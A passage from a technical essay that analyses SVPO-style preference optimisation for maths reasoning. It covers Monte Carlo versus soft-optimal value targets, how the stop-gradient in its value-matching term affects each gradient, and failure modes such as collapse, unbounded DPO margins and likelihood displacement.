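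The defence fails for cousins. The probabilities of the possible next steps must add up to one after every prefix, so each parent has its own normalising constant. Siblings share a parent, so the constant cancels, but it need not cancel for cousins because they have different parents. For example, a question might have two possible first steps, $a$ and $b$, and two possible second steps after each. The reference policy gives both options equal probability at every step.

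| Prefix | Success rate | Monte Carlo value | Soft-optimal value, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 50% | 0 | 0.931 |
| $a$, then $a_1$ | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| $a$, then $a_2$ | 0% | −1 | −1 |
| $b$ | 50% | 0 | 0.931 |
| $b$, then either second step | 50% | 0 | 0.931 |

With Monte Carlo targets, the siblings $a$ and $b$ should have $u = 0$, and so should the two steps after $b$, so the policy must not favour either step in each pair. The cousins $a_1$ and $b_1$ should have $u = 1$, so the odds of $a_1$ against $b_1$ must rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. But $a_1$ already follows $a$ half the time, so even a policy that always chose it after $a$ would only double its probability, giving $u = 0.1 \times \log 2 = 0.069$. No policy can therefore meet all these targets at once. The soft-optimal difference between the cousins is $1 - 0.931 = 0.069$, which is exactly the gap that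 the policy can reach.

A set of values can match some policy at every prefix only if $e^{V/\beta}$ at each prefix equals its average over the next steps. $V^*$ satisfies this by construction. With Monte Carlo values, $V$ itself equals its average over the next steps, and both conditions hold only when the next step makes no difference to the value. About half of SVPO's rejected texts are siblings. For the other half, even a perfectly accurate Monte Carlo head would usually give targets that conflict with those for the siblings.

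### How much the choice matters in practice

With rewards of ±1, both kinds of value at least rank prefixes in the same order, because $V^*$ increases with the success rate. With graded rewards, the order can differ too. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a tree whose left branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while the right branch gives 1 with a probability of 5% and otherwise 0. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so the Monte Carlo value is higher on the left. At $\beta = 0.1$, the soft-optimal values are 0.1 and 0.70, so the right branch ranks higher, as it should for a policy that can learn to find the reward of 1.

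Zhou and colleagues also compared the two on mathematics problems. They left the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model unchanged and used a 1-billion-parameter model to adjust the larger model's token probabilities during generation. Their method uses soft-optimal values, and the baseline, CD, uses Monte Carlo values.

| Model and test | Accuracy, unadjusted | Accuracy, Monte Carlo | Accuracy, soft-optimal | KL, Monte Carlo | KL, soft-optimal |
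|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Accuracy differs by only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points, but using Monte Carlo values moved the model two to three times as far from its starting point, for slightly worse results. This would be expected if those values imply shifts far larger than the optimal ones. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two methods as described also differ in their loss and in how they collect data.

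One can still argue that a large target is useful for SVPO. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the optimal policy's log-probability gap between two answers is the reference policy's gap plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. If the reference policy favours the worse answer strongly enough, the optimal policy favours it too. The same holds for prefixes, with $V^*$ in place of the reward. In the example with success rates of 90% and 10%, suppose the reference policy is twenty times as likely to write the worse step. After a shift by a factor of 9, the worse step is still more likely, so greedy decoding would choose it. A shift by a factor of $e^{16}$ would make the better step more likely. Someone who mainly wants greedy decoding to pick the better step may therefore prefer the Monte Carlo target, but the KL-regularised objective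 doesn't justify it.

### The range argument

Chen and colleagues address scale by looking at the ranges of the two scores. The tanh keeps $v$ between −2 and 2, so a policy whose $u$ matches $v$ multiplies the odds by a factor $e^{v/\beta}$ between $e^{-2/\beta}$ and $e^{2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the limits are $e^{-20}$ and $e^{20}$, or roughly 1/(485 million) and 485 million. Given the precision of computer arithmetic, they consider this equivalent to the whole range from zero to infinity. When $\beta$ is large, the range shrinks towards 1, and they conclude that the term keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

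"Equivalent to infinity" is misleading, although the arithmetic is right. Training code works with log-probabilities, where 20 is an ordinary number. The 20 units are also spread over every token in which the two texts differ. If the whole gap comes from one step of 60 tokens, that is 0.33 per token, so each token's probability changes by a factor of 1.4 on average. For a step of 200 tokens, the factor is 1.1.

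Models can move much further than this. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO and measured KL divergences of 0.83 per token at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$. At 0.54 per token, 20 units accumulate in 37 tokens. These coefficients are much smaller than SVPO's, and the divergence of sampled text isn't the same as a gap between two given steps, so the figures only show what is possible. The DPO loss itself is better evidence at $\beta = 0.1$. When $u$ reaches 2, the weight on the loss's gradient is still 24% of its starting value, so the loss keeps pushing $u$ past anything $v$ can match.

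The tanh limits the value head to the right range. With rewards of ±1, soft-optimal values also lie between −1 and 1, so the optimal policy's $u$ stays within ±2, however long the texts are. A policy whose $u$ falls outside ±2 has moved further than the reward justifies at that $\beta$.

Most of that range comes from making wrong answers less likely. Suppose the reference policy solves a question half the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy doubles the probability of each correct answer, a change of 0.7 in log-probability, and lowers the log-probability of each wrong one by 19.3. Correct answers have little room to rise because probabilities can't total more than one.

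### The two roles of $\beta$

$\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence, so its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying a reward by $c$ has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. For example, scoring answers as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1 halves the distance between right and wrong, so $\beta = 0.1$ on the 0-to-1 scale is equivalent to $\beta = 0.2$ on the −1-to-1 scale. They add that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still lead to different policies. Monte Carlo and soft-optimal values in SVPO are related in this way.

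In DPO, the unit comes from the noise in the judge's choices. Kruzhilov shows that the coefficient in the DPO loss is the weight on the divergence penalty divided by the scale of this noise, which is larger when the judge picks the worse answer more often. SVPO uses the same $\beta$ and $u$ in its DPO loss and its regularisation term. In the DPO loss, $u = 2$ means that a judge would choose the preferred text 88% of the time, while in the regularisation term it is the distance between a finished correct answer and a finished wrong one. These meanings agree only if the judge picks the correct answer in such a pair 88% of the time, but the search picks it every time. Even with a perfect value head, the two losses would pull $u$ towards different numbers.

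The coefficient also affects the speed of training. A small $\beta$ permits a large divergence, but the model moves towards it slowly because $\beta$ multiplies the DPO gradient. In Kruzhilov's experiments, which used plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, the first gradients were proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%. Very small values left the model almost where it started, and the divergence peaked near $\beta = 0.002$ before falling again at larger values. AdamW, the optimiser that Chen and colleagues use, partly hides this effect because it rescales each update.

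The same thing happens in the regularisation term. If $\Delta$ is the log-probability gap relative to the reference policy, then $u = \beta\Delta$, and the derivative of $(\beta\Delta - v)^2$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $2\beta(\beta\Delta - v)$. With $v = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the term is zero when $\Delta = 5$, and its derivative at the start of training, when $\Delta = 0$, is −0.1. Halving $\beta$ moves the target to $\Delta = 10$ and halves the initial derivative.

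### Training prefix scores directly

If soft-optimal values are hard to estimate, one could in theory get them from the log-ratios of a model trained only on complete answers, because an exact fit on every possible answer determines the score of every prefix. In practice, a model sees only a few answers to each question. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that such training leaves prefix scores poorly determined because it constrains only each answer's total score. The model can distribute that total over the tokens in many ways, and may assign some of it to formatting that happens to correlate with correct answers.

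The remedy is to train the log-ratio at every prefix. Let $L_t$ be the log-ratio of the first $t$ tokens. If we ignore a margin in the loss, the model learns to predict the final outcome from $\sigma(\beta L_t / t)$, and every prefix of a correct answer gets the label 1, even if it contains a bad step. These labels work for the same reason as Monte Carlo estimation. A prefix that usually leads to failure appears mostly in failed answers, so its labels average to its success rate. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached an average F1 score of 39.1. The same model reached 27.8 when trained with DPO and 25.4 when trained with outcome labels on complete answers only.

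This supports SVPO's decision to train on partial solutions, but the scores are on yet another scale. Gao and colleagues divide the total log-ratio by $t$ because it tends to grow with length. For their model to assign a 90% chance of success at both 50 and 500 tokens, the log-ratio must be ten times as large at 500. The optimal policy's log-ratio depends only on $V^*$ and does not grow this way. Their reward model can differ from the optimal policy in this respect because it is separate from the policy that writes the answers, whereas in SVPO the log-ratio that should match the value head belongs to the policy itself.

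A model whose log-ratios score solutions well doesn't necessarily write good solutions, either. Yuan and colleagues trained several models, used each model's log-ratios to pick the best of many sampled solutions, and then tested the same models at solving problems. Only one model improved at solving problems, and its log-ratios were the worst at picking solutions.

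## What the stop-gradient does to each gradient

The previous calculations give good reasons for $u$ and $v$ to differ at $\beta = 0.1$, but the regularisation term still pulls them together. The stop-gradient determines which of them moves. To see how, we first ignore the network and treat $u$ and $v$ as two numbers that gradient descent can change independently.

### The squared term on its own

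Without a stop-gradient, the term is $\lambda(u-v)^2$, and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u} = 2\lambda(u-v), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial v} = -2\lambda(u-v)$$

The loss term's derivatives with respect to $u$ and $v$ have equal size and opposite signs. Replacing $v$ with $\mathrm{sg}[v]$ sets the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero and leaves the other unchanged. For any given $u$ and $v$, the stop-gradient therefore removes the term's correction to the value head without changing its correction to the policy.

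Suppose $u$ starts at 0, $v$ starts at 0.8, and no other loss acts on them. With $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the first few steps are:

| Step | $u$, with stop-gradient | $v$, with stop-gradient | $u$, without | $v$, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| End | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

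With the stop-gradient, $v$ stays at 0.8 and $u$ rises from 0 to match it. Without the stop-gradient, each step adds to $u$ the amount it subtracts from $v$, so their sum stays at 0.8 and both end at 0.4.

$u$ and $v$ meet at 0.4 only if they learn at the same rate. If $u$ learned nine times as fast as $v$, they would meet at 0.72, and if $v$ learned nine times as fast as $u$, they would meet at 0.08. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) derives the same kind of result for $N$ data points that a squared error ties to one shared label, when the points and the label can all move. The label ends at the average of the $N+1$ starting positions, which is the midpoint when $N = 1$.

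Neither 0.8 nor 0.4 reflects any evidence about the two answers, because the squared term contains no data. That term can only make the two scores agree, whether or not they are correct. Any information about the answers has to come from the other losses, and the placement of the stop-gradient determines which score the other is trained to match.

A stop-gradient has this effect only if it is one-sided. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, consider a symmetric loss in which each of two outputs must match a frozen copy of the other. In the notation used here, this is $\tfrac12(u-\mathrm{sg}[v])^2 + \tfrac12(v-\mathrm{sg}[u])^2$. Its derivatives with respect to $u$ and $v$ are $u-v$ and $v-u$, half those of the plain $(u-v)^2$, so the two stop-gradients together only halve the loss's weight.

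### Which score follows which

The derivatives show that the policy learns to match the value head, although the abstract of the SVPO paper describes the value model as replicating the implicit reward.

The rest of the paper is consistent with the formula. Chen and colleagues call $v$ the target label of the regularisation term and say that the value model guides the policy's preference learning. The abstract is defensible only in a looser sense, in that the head and the policy learn from the same pairs in the same order and so end up with similar rankings.

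Implementing the abstract literally would mean moving the stop-gradient to the other score and using $(\mathrm{sg}[u]-v)^2$. The policy would then get no gradient from the term, so the term would no longer restrain it. The DPO loss would keep raising $u$, and the term would draw the head's output $v$ up with it, against the pull of the head's own training data. If the term had a large weight, $v$ would follow $u$ closely until the tanh stopped it near 2.

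### The full loss, with numbers

The other losses change the picture, since each of them pulls on one of the two scores. Consider one pair of partial solutions whose search values are 0.25 and −0.25, so the labels differ by 0.5. If the head's outputs are $v/2$ and $-v/2$, each squared error is $(v-0.5)^2/4$. Adding the two and multiplying by SVPO's weight of 0.25 gives $(v-0.5)^2/8$. With a margin of $\gamma = 0.5$, the loss for the pair is

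$$L(u,v) = -\log\sigma(u) + \tfrac14\max(0,\,0.5-v) + \tfrac18(v-0.5)^2 + \lambda(u-v)^2$$

A resting point is a pair of values at which neither number has any reason to move. For the policy, the condition is the same with and without the stop-gradient. The derivative of the DPO loss is $-\sigma(-u)$, so this loss pushes $u$ upwards with a force of $\sigma(-u)$, and the regularisation term has to balance it:

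$$\sigma(-u) = 2\lambda(u-v)$$

The left side is always positive, so at rest $u$ is always larger than $v$. No finite weight makes them equal.

With the stop-gradient, only the margin loss and the squared error act on the head. Both push $v$ up when it is below 0.5, and the squared error pulls it down when it is above 0.5, so $v$ settles at 0.5 regardless of the policy. For $\lambda = 1$, the policy's gradient is then zero when $\sigma(-u) = 2(u-0.5)$, which holds at $u \approx 0.67$, where both sides are about 0.34.

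Without the stop-gradient, the regularisation term also pulls the head upwards, towards $u$. The head rests where $(v-0.5)/4 = 2\lambda(u-v)$. By the policy's condition, the right side equals $\sigma(-u)$, so

$$v = 0.5 + 4\,\sigma(-u)$$

Whatever push remains in the DPO loss now reaches the value head in full and displaces it by four times that amount. Substituting this into the policy's condition leaves one equation in $u$, which is easy to solve numerically:

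| $\lambda$ | $v$, with stop-gradient | $u$, with stop-gradient | $v$, without | $u$, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 2.96 | 0.69 | 3.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 4.76 | 0.53 | 4.76 |

At $\lambda = 1$, as in the printed formula, the stop-gradient has a large effect. The labels imply that the better step raises the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points. Without the stop-gradient, the head would predict about 65 points, because the matching term would also pull it toward the policy's implicit reward. At the published weight of 0.001, this pull is so weak that deleting the `detach()` from the code would hardly matter. The head would predict 27 points, and $u$ would be the same to two decimals.

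The example simplifies several things:

- It leaves out the supervised loss, which has a weight of 5. That loss raises the probability of correct solutions and would mostly push $u$ higher.
- It adds the two squared errors on values. Averaging them instead halves the grip of the labels on the head. Without the stop-gradient, $v$ and $u$ then rest at 1.68 and 1.75 for $\lambda = 1$, and at 0.57 and 4.77 for $\lambda = 0.001$. The results with the stop-gradient don't change.
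- It follows a single pair that always appears in the same order. If the same two texts appeared nine times in one order and once in the other, the DPO loss alone would rest at $u = \log 9 \approx 2.2$.
- It treats $u$ and $v$ as independent, although in SVPO they come from one network.

The learning rates affect how fast the two outputs move but not where they settle, because both gradients must still be zero at that point. The tanh doesn't change that point either, as long as both outputs stay within its range.

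With these weights, $v$ settles at 0.5 for every pair whose labels differ by 0 to 0.5. If the labels differ by 0.2, for example, the margin loss pushes $v$ up with a constant force of 0.25 below $v = 0.5$. The squared error pulls it down with a force of $(v-0.2)/4$, which is at most 0.075, so $v$ still rises to 0.5. When the labels differ by more than 0.5, $v$ can match the difference. For the sibling steps C and D in the AlphaMath tree, whose search values differ by 1.11, $v$ would settle at 1.11, and at $\lambda = 0.001$ the policy would settle at $u \approx 4.88$.

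### A limit on DPO's endless push

The DPO loss alone has no minimum at any finite $u$ for such a pair, because the gradient factor $\sigma(-u)$ shrinks as $u$ grows but never reaches zero. Fisch and colleagues prove a version of this for whole datasets. If no answer appears in more than one pair and the model can set each answer's probability freely, then $u$ goes to infinity for every pair as the DPO loss approaches its minimum. This holds for every positive $\beta$, though they note that $\beta$ can slow the approach to this degenerate solution.

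Any positive $\lambda$ changes the destination. As $u$ grows, the force from the DPO loss fades while the pull of the regularisation term grows in proportion to the gap, so the two must balance somewhere. With $v = 0.5$ and the published weight, the forces on $u$ are:

| $u$ | Push from the DPO loss | Pull of the regularisation term | DPO push relative to the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 up | 0.001 up | 500 times |
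| 0.5 | 0.378 up | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.119 up | 0.003 down | 40 times |
| 4 | 0.018 up | 0.007 down | 2.6 times |
| 4.76 | 0.0085 up | 0.0085 down | equal |
| 6 | 0.0025 up | 0.011 down | 0.2 times |

At the start of training, when $u = 0$, the term's gradient points in the same direction as the DPO loss's gradient and is 500 times smaller. When $u$ is between 0.5 and about 4, the term's gradient weakly opposes the DPO gradient. AdamW does not change these ratios, since it rescales the combined gradient rather than each loss's gradient separately.

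The policy may also stop well short of the balance point. Under plain gradient descent with only the DPO loss acting on $u$, reaching 4.76 would take about 14 times as long as reaching 2, because the gradient shrinks sharply as $u$ grows. SVPO makes a single pass over its data. If a pair's $u$ is still around 2 when training ends, the term has had almost no effect on that pair.

At the balance point, $u$ is still much larger than $v$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a value difference of 0.5 corresponds to a shift of 5 in the log-probability gap between the two texts. The shift at the balance point is 47.6, more than twice the shift of 20 that matches the head's largest possible difference. In this example, limiting $u$ to 2 would require $\lambda \approx 0.04$, or 40 times the published weight, and bringing it within 0.1 of $v$ would require $\lambda \approx 1.8$.

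The value head has little influence on where the limit lies. If $v$ rises from 0.5 to its maximum of 2, the resting point of $u$ moves only from 4.76 to 5.08, about a fifth of the change in $v$. If the head were removed from the term, leaving the plain penalty $0.001\,u^2$, $u$ would still rest at about 4.7. In this simplified setting, the published term puts nearly the same limit on every pair, whether the value difference is large or small. Chen and colleagues compared SVPO with and without the term, but a run with the plain penalty would show whether the value head's predictions contribute anything through the term.

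With $\lambda = 1$, the policy picks up about nine tenths of any small change in $v$, so the term works as described. But the policy would also pick up the value head's errors, and the earlier problem with Monte Carlo targets for cousins would matter much more. A small $\lambda$ makes the policy less sensitive to a questionable target.

### An update rule without a function to minimise

With a stop-gradient, training can raise the printed loss even when the code has no bug. At $\lambda = 1$, the printed loss has its minimum of 0.31 at $u = 1.39$ and $v = 1.29$, but SVPO's updates come to rest at $u = 0.67$ and $v = 0.50$, where the loss is 0.44. If training started at the minimum, the labels would pull $v$ down to 0.50 and the policy would follow, so the loss would rise from 0.31 to 0.44.

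As Yao and colleagues note, the stop-gradient doesn't change the value of the loss at any $u$ and $v$, but the updates no longer follow the loss's direction of steepest descent.

When $\lambda \neq 0$, the two updates in SVPO do not descend any single smooth function $J(u,v)$. If they did, the derivative of the policy's gradient with respect to $v$ would equal the derivative of the head's gradient with respect to $u$, since the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The policy's gradient is $-\sigma(-u) + 2\lambda(u-v)$, which changes with $v$ at a rate of $-2\lambda$. The head's gradient doesn't contain $u$, so its rate is 0. The two rates are equal only if $\lambda = 0$.

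In *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow*, Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues (2026) apply this test to a two-parameter example of their image-generation method and reach the same conclusion. They suggest treating such training as a two-player game. In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the result for networks that learn image representations by matching a frozen copy of their own output. Except in special cases, these networks' updates are not the gradient of any smooth function.

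In SVPO, the head minimises its own losses independently of the policy. The policy minimises the DPO loss plus the regularisation term, with the head's current output treated as fixed. Chen and He guessed that their image method works similarly, alternating between two sets of variables and holding one fixed while improving the other.

Shen and colleagues point out that updates that are not the gradient of any single function can, in principle, cycle forever. This cannot happen in the two-number version of SVPO, because the value head's updates don't depend on the policy. $v$ therefore settles on its own, and $u$ then follows gradient descent on a fixed function with one minimum.

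Shen and colleagues also give a general rule for where such training stops. Suppose a model's output appears once outside the stop-gradient, in a squared error against a frozen target, and the target is affine in the data. If the model has unlimited capacity, training stops exactly where the output equals the average target. The rule covers temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train value functions in reinforcement learning, in which the target contains the model's own estimate for the next state. SVPO's regularisation term has this form, and training on it alone would stop at $u = v$. The DPO loss also acts on $u$ and moves the stopping point up by $\sigma(-u)/(2\lambda)$.

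A stop-gradient loss is not inherently worse than an ordinary one. Goldstein and colleagues give an example where the minimum of the printed formula is the wrong answer. They used MeanFlow, a method for generating images in very few steps, which trains a network against a target that contains the network's own derivatives and a noisy sample. They applied it to a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. With the stop-gradient, the updates lead to those values. Without the stop-gradient, they lead to a standard deviation of 0.41, because the network can lower its loss by making its own target less noisy.

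SVPO has a related weakness without the stop-gradient, because the model can reduce the squared gap by moving the value head away from the search results. This happens at $\lambda = 1$, and the stop-gradient prevents it. The resting point at $v = 0.50$ is therefore better for anyone who wants the head's outputs to remain meaningful as forecasts, even though the printed loss is higher there.

### The shared trunk

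In the actual model, $u$ and $v$ are not independent, because both depend on the shared trunk. The stop-gradient blocks only the direct path through $v$. When the regularisation term's gradient updates the trunk, it changes $u$, but it also changes the hidden states fed to the head, and therefore $v$.

A toy model shows how large this effect can be. Let $u = a + s$ and $v = b + s$, where $s$ stands for the shared parameters, and start again from $u = 0$ and $v = 0.8$ with only the squared term. With the stop-gradient, each update raises $a$ and $s$ by the same amount, so $u$ rises twice as fast as $v$. The gap closes only when both reach 1.6, so the target $v$ has doubled despite the stop-gradient. Without the stop-gradient, the two corrections to $s$ cancel, and the scores meet at 0.4 as before.

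If the shared parameters affected the scores in opposite directions, with $v = b - s$, the stop-gradient version would instead end at about 0.53. The claim that only the policy moves therefore holds exactly when the scores can vary independently, but in a shared network the value head can drift in either direction. In SVPO, the margin loss and the squared error on search values counteract this drift.

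At a weight of 0.001, the regularisation term contributes little to this drift. The DPO and supervised losses send far larger gradients through the same trunk, and they change the value head's inputs whether or not the term contains a stop-gradient. Isolating the value head completely from the policy's updates would require a separate value network, and SVPO would lose the memory savings of a shared trunk.

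## Ways the two scores can degenerate, and what prevents each

Chen and colleagues say only that they detach the gradient of $v$ "to prevent model degeneration". They don't say what would degenerate, and they report no run without the stop-gradient. A loss of this kind can fail in at least five ways. The stop-gradient matters for only some of them, and most of the protection comes from the other losses.

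### Agreement without content

The squared term is zero wherever $u = v$, including at $u = v = 0$. A model can therefore minimize it by giving every text the same score, which makes the scores useless for ranking.

Researchers who study image representations call this failure collapse. Chen and He's method, SimSiam, distorts an image in two random ways, passes both versions through the same network and trains the two outputs to match. It uses no labels and never compares different images, so the network could minimize the loss by outputting the same vector for every image. Chen and He trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then fitted a linear classifier to the outputs. With the stop-gradient, the classifier was right 67.7% of the time. Without it, the loss fell to its minimum almost at once, the outputs became constant, and accuracy was 0.1%, which is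 chance.

SimSiam needs both a stop-gradient and a predictor, a small extra network on the side that receives the gradient, to prevent collapse. When Chen and He removed the predictor and kept the stop-gradient, accuracy was again 0.1%. In *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*, Lee and Lee (2023) avoided collapse even without a predictor by choosing where to apply the stop-gradient. Their method takes two images at a time and finds the two closest outputs that belong to different images. These two outputs tend to move apart because the method moves each one towards the output for the other version of its own image.

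Yao and colleagues' model is closer to SVPO because it has classes. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with learned rather than fixed vectors for the ten labels. A squared error pulled each image's vector and its label's vector together. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell, although the loss kept improving, because the label vectors were drifting towards each other.

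They trace the drift to samples that the network cannot assign consistently to one class. If a fraction $r$ of the samples pulls on every label, each label vector $v_i$ comes to rest where

$$v_i = (1-r)\,v_i + r\,\bar v$$

with $\bar v$ the average label vector. For any $r > 0$, the only solution is $v_i = \bar v$, so all labels coincide. The drift is slow when $r$ is small, which explains why accuracy improves first. Adding a linear projection and a stop-gradient kept the labels apart and accuracy high, though in a single run of 200 passes over the data.

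The analogy with SVPO fails because SVPO's value head is trained on fixed search values and its DPO loss uses a fixed order for each pair. Yao and colleagues note that ordinary classification, which also has fixed labels, does not collapse. At $u = v = 0$, the DPO loss pushes $u$ up with a force of 0.5 and the margin loss pushes $v$ up with a force of 0.25, so the model cannot stay there, with or without a stop-gradient. Contradictory labels don't cause collapse either. If the same text has a search value of 0.6 in one tree and 0.2 in another, minimizing the squared error gives a prediction of 0.4 for that text and doesn't affect the predictions for other texts. As the resting points showed, removing the stop-gradient makes $v$ too large rather than shrinking it to zero.

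The anchors (the margin loss and the search values) therefore prevent the two scores from agreeing on meaningless numbers. With the stop-gradient alone, the policy would learn to match whatever the head happened to output.

### Implicit differences without a limit

The DPO loss has the opposite problem, since it always falls as $u$ grows. $u$ therefore goes to infinity in the setting that Fisch and colleagues analyse, where no answer appears in more than one pair.

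A corollary describes the policies at this limit. They give no probability to any rejected answer and some probability, however small, to every preferred one. The loss doesn't determine where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer in a pair a probability of 1%, and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
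|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 50% | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 50% | 0.01 |
| Degenerate | 0.0001% | 10⁻²⁶ | 99.9999% | 0.01 |

In both rows the preferred answer is $10^{20}$ times as likely as the rejected one, so $u = 4.6$ and the losses are identical, even though the second policy almost never writes the preferred answer.

SVPO pairs one preferred text with several rejected ones, so its pairs don't meet the exact condition, but the conclusion still holds within a search tree. Preferred texts lie on a path to a correct answer and rejected texts don't, so no preferred text begins with a rejected one. A policy can therefore give every rejected text a probability near zero and still generate all the preferred ones. Only a text that is preferred in one tree and rejected in another would limit $u$.

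A finite target removes these optima, because the squared error $(u-v)^2$ grows without limit as $u$ does. Fisch and colleagues similarly note that any reward model with finite rewards implies a preference probability below 1, which a finite reward gap can produce.

The target has to stay finite. If the value head had no tanh and no search values to fit, and the regularisation term also trained it, $u$ and $v$ could go to infinity together while all three parts of the printed SVPO loss approached zero. In SVPO, the tanh alone prevents this, and the search values and the stop-gradient keep $v$ well below the tanh's limit.

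The supervised loss can't replace a finite target. It raises the probability of correct solutions but doesn't keep the probability of rejected ones from falling, so $u$ can still be infinite. Fisch and colleagues show that a penalty produces a finite optimum if it also applies when the policy gives rejected answers too little probability.

### A saturated value head

The tanh keeps the head's outputs between −1 and 1, but outputs close to either limit are nearly useless for comparing candidates. Chen and colleagues tested margins $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 and measured beam search accuracy on MATH. Accuracy dropped at $\gamma = 0$ and when $\gamma$ was too large. They attribute the drop at large $\gamma$ to outputs being squeezed towards −1 or 1.

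An example shows how a large margin does this. Take two partial solutions with search values of 0.6 and 0.4, and let the head minimise the margin loss and the two squared errors, each with a weight of 0.25:

| Margin $\gamma$ | Output, preferred | Output, rejected | Implied chances of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 80% and 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 87.5% and 62.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% and 50% |

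With $\gamma = 1$, the head has to output a value near 1 even when a step has only a modest advantage. Beam search often has to choose between several promising steps, and if all of them score close to 1, the ranking depends on tiny differences. Recovery is also slow because the gradient through the tanh is multiplied by $1 - V^2$, where $V$ is the output. At an output of 0.99, that factor is about 0.02.

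Without the stop-gradient, the regularisation term would worsen the problem by pulling $v$ up towards $u$, though only slightly at the published weight. A moderate margin and the squared error on search values therefore protect the head more than the stop-gradient does. The test of different margins only partly supports this, because Chen and colleagues did not vary the stop-gradient.

### Preferred answers that become less likely

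The useful and degenerate policies in the earlier table have the same $u$, so any loss that depends only on $u$ has the same value for both. This includes the regularisation term, even if $v$ is perfect.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the resulting failure "likelihood displacement", in which the preferred answer becomes less likely even as the gap between the two answers widens. They produced it with DPO in a very simple setting, training on one prompt at a time with single-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

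| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The second row is harmless, since the model still agrees. In the other two rows, training moved probability to tokens with the opposite meaning. The same thing can happen with full answers. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

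Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. The two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

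Suppose the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts have gradients $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$. A small step along $g_w - g_l$ changes these log-probabilities in proportion to −1 and −3. Both texts become less likely, but the rejected one falls faster, so $u$ rises as intended. The preferred text loses probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$.

The regularisation term also depends on the parameters only through $u$, so its gradient lies along the same line and can point either with the DPO step or against it. Stopping $u$ earlier may limit the damage, but the term cannot separately raise the probability of the preferred text. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO, a variant of DPO that replaces its loss with a squared error between the gap and a fixed, finite target. This is good evidence that a finite target does not solve the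 problem.

Fisch and colleagues analyse a toy language model that ignores word order, which makes it possible to follow the lost probability. Suppose such a model has a vocabulary of five words, *a* to *e*, all equally likely at first. The preferred text is "a b c d", the rejected one is "a b c e", and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO raises the score of *d* and lowers that of *e* by the same amount:

| $u$ | "a b c d" | "a b c e" | "d d d d" |
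|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 0.22% | 0.08% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 41% |

If the value head's target is $v = 0.5$, the squared term is exactly zero in the last row. At that point, the preferred text has lost about 86% of its original probability, and the model mostly repeats the one word that distinguished the preferred text.

The preferred text first gains probability and then loses it, as happens in some real models. Jian and colleagues observed this in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and *ACPO* (2026) reports it for models that process both images and text. A check early in training can therefore miss the problem.

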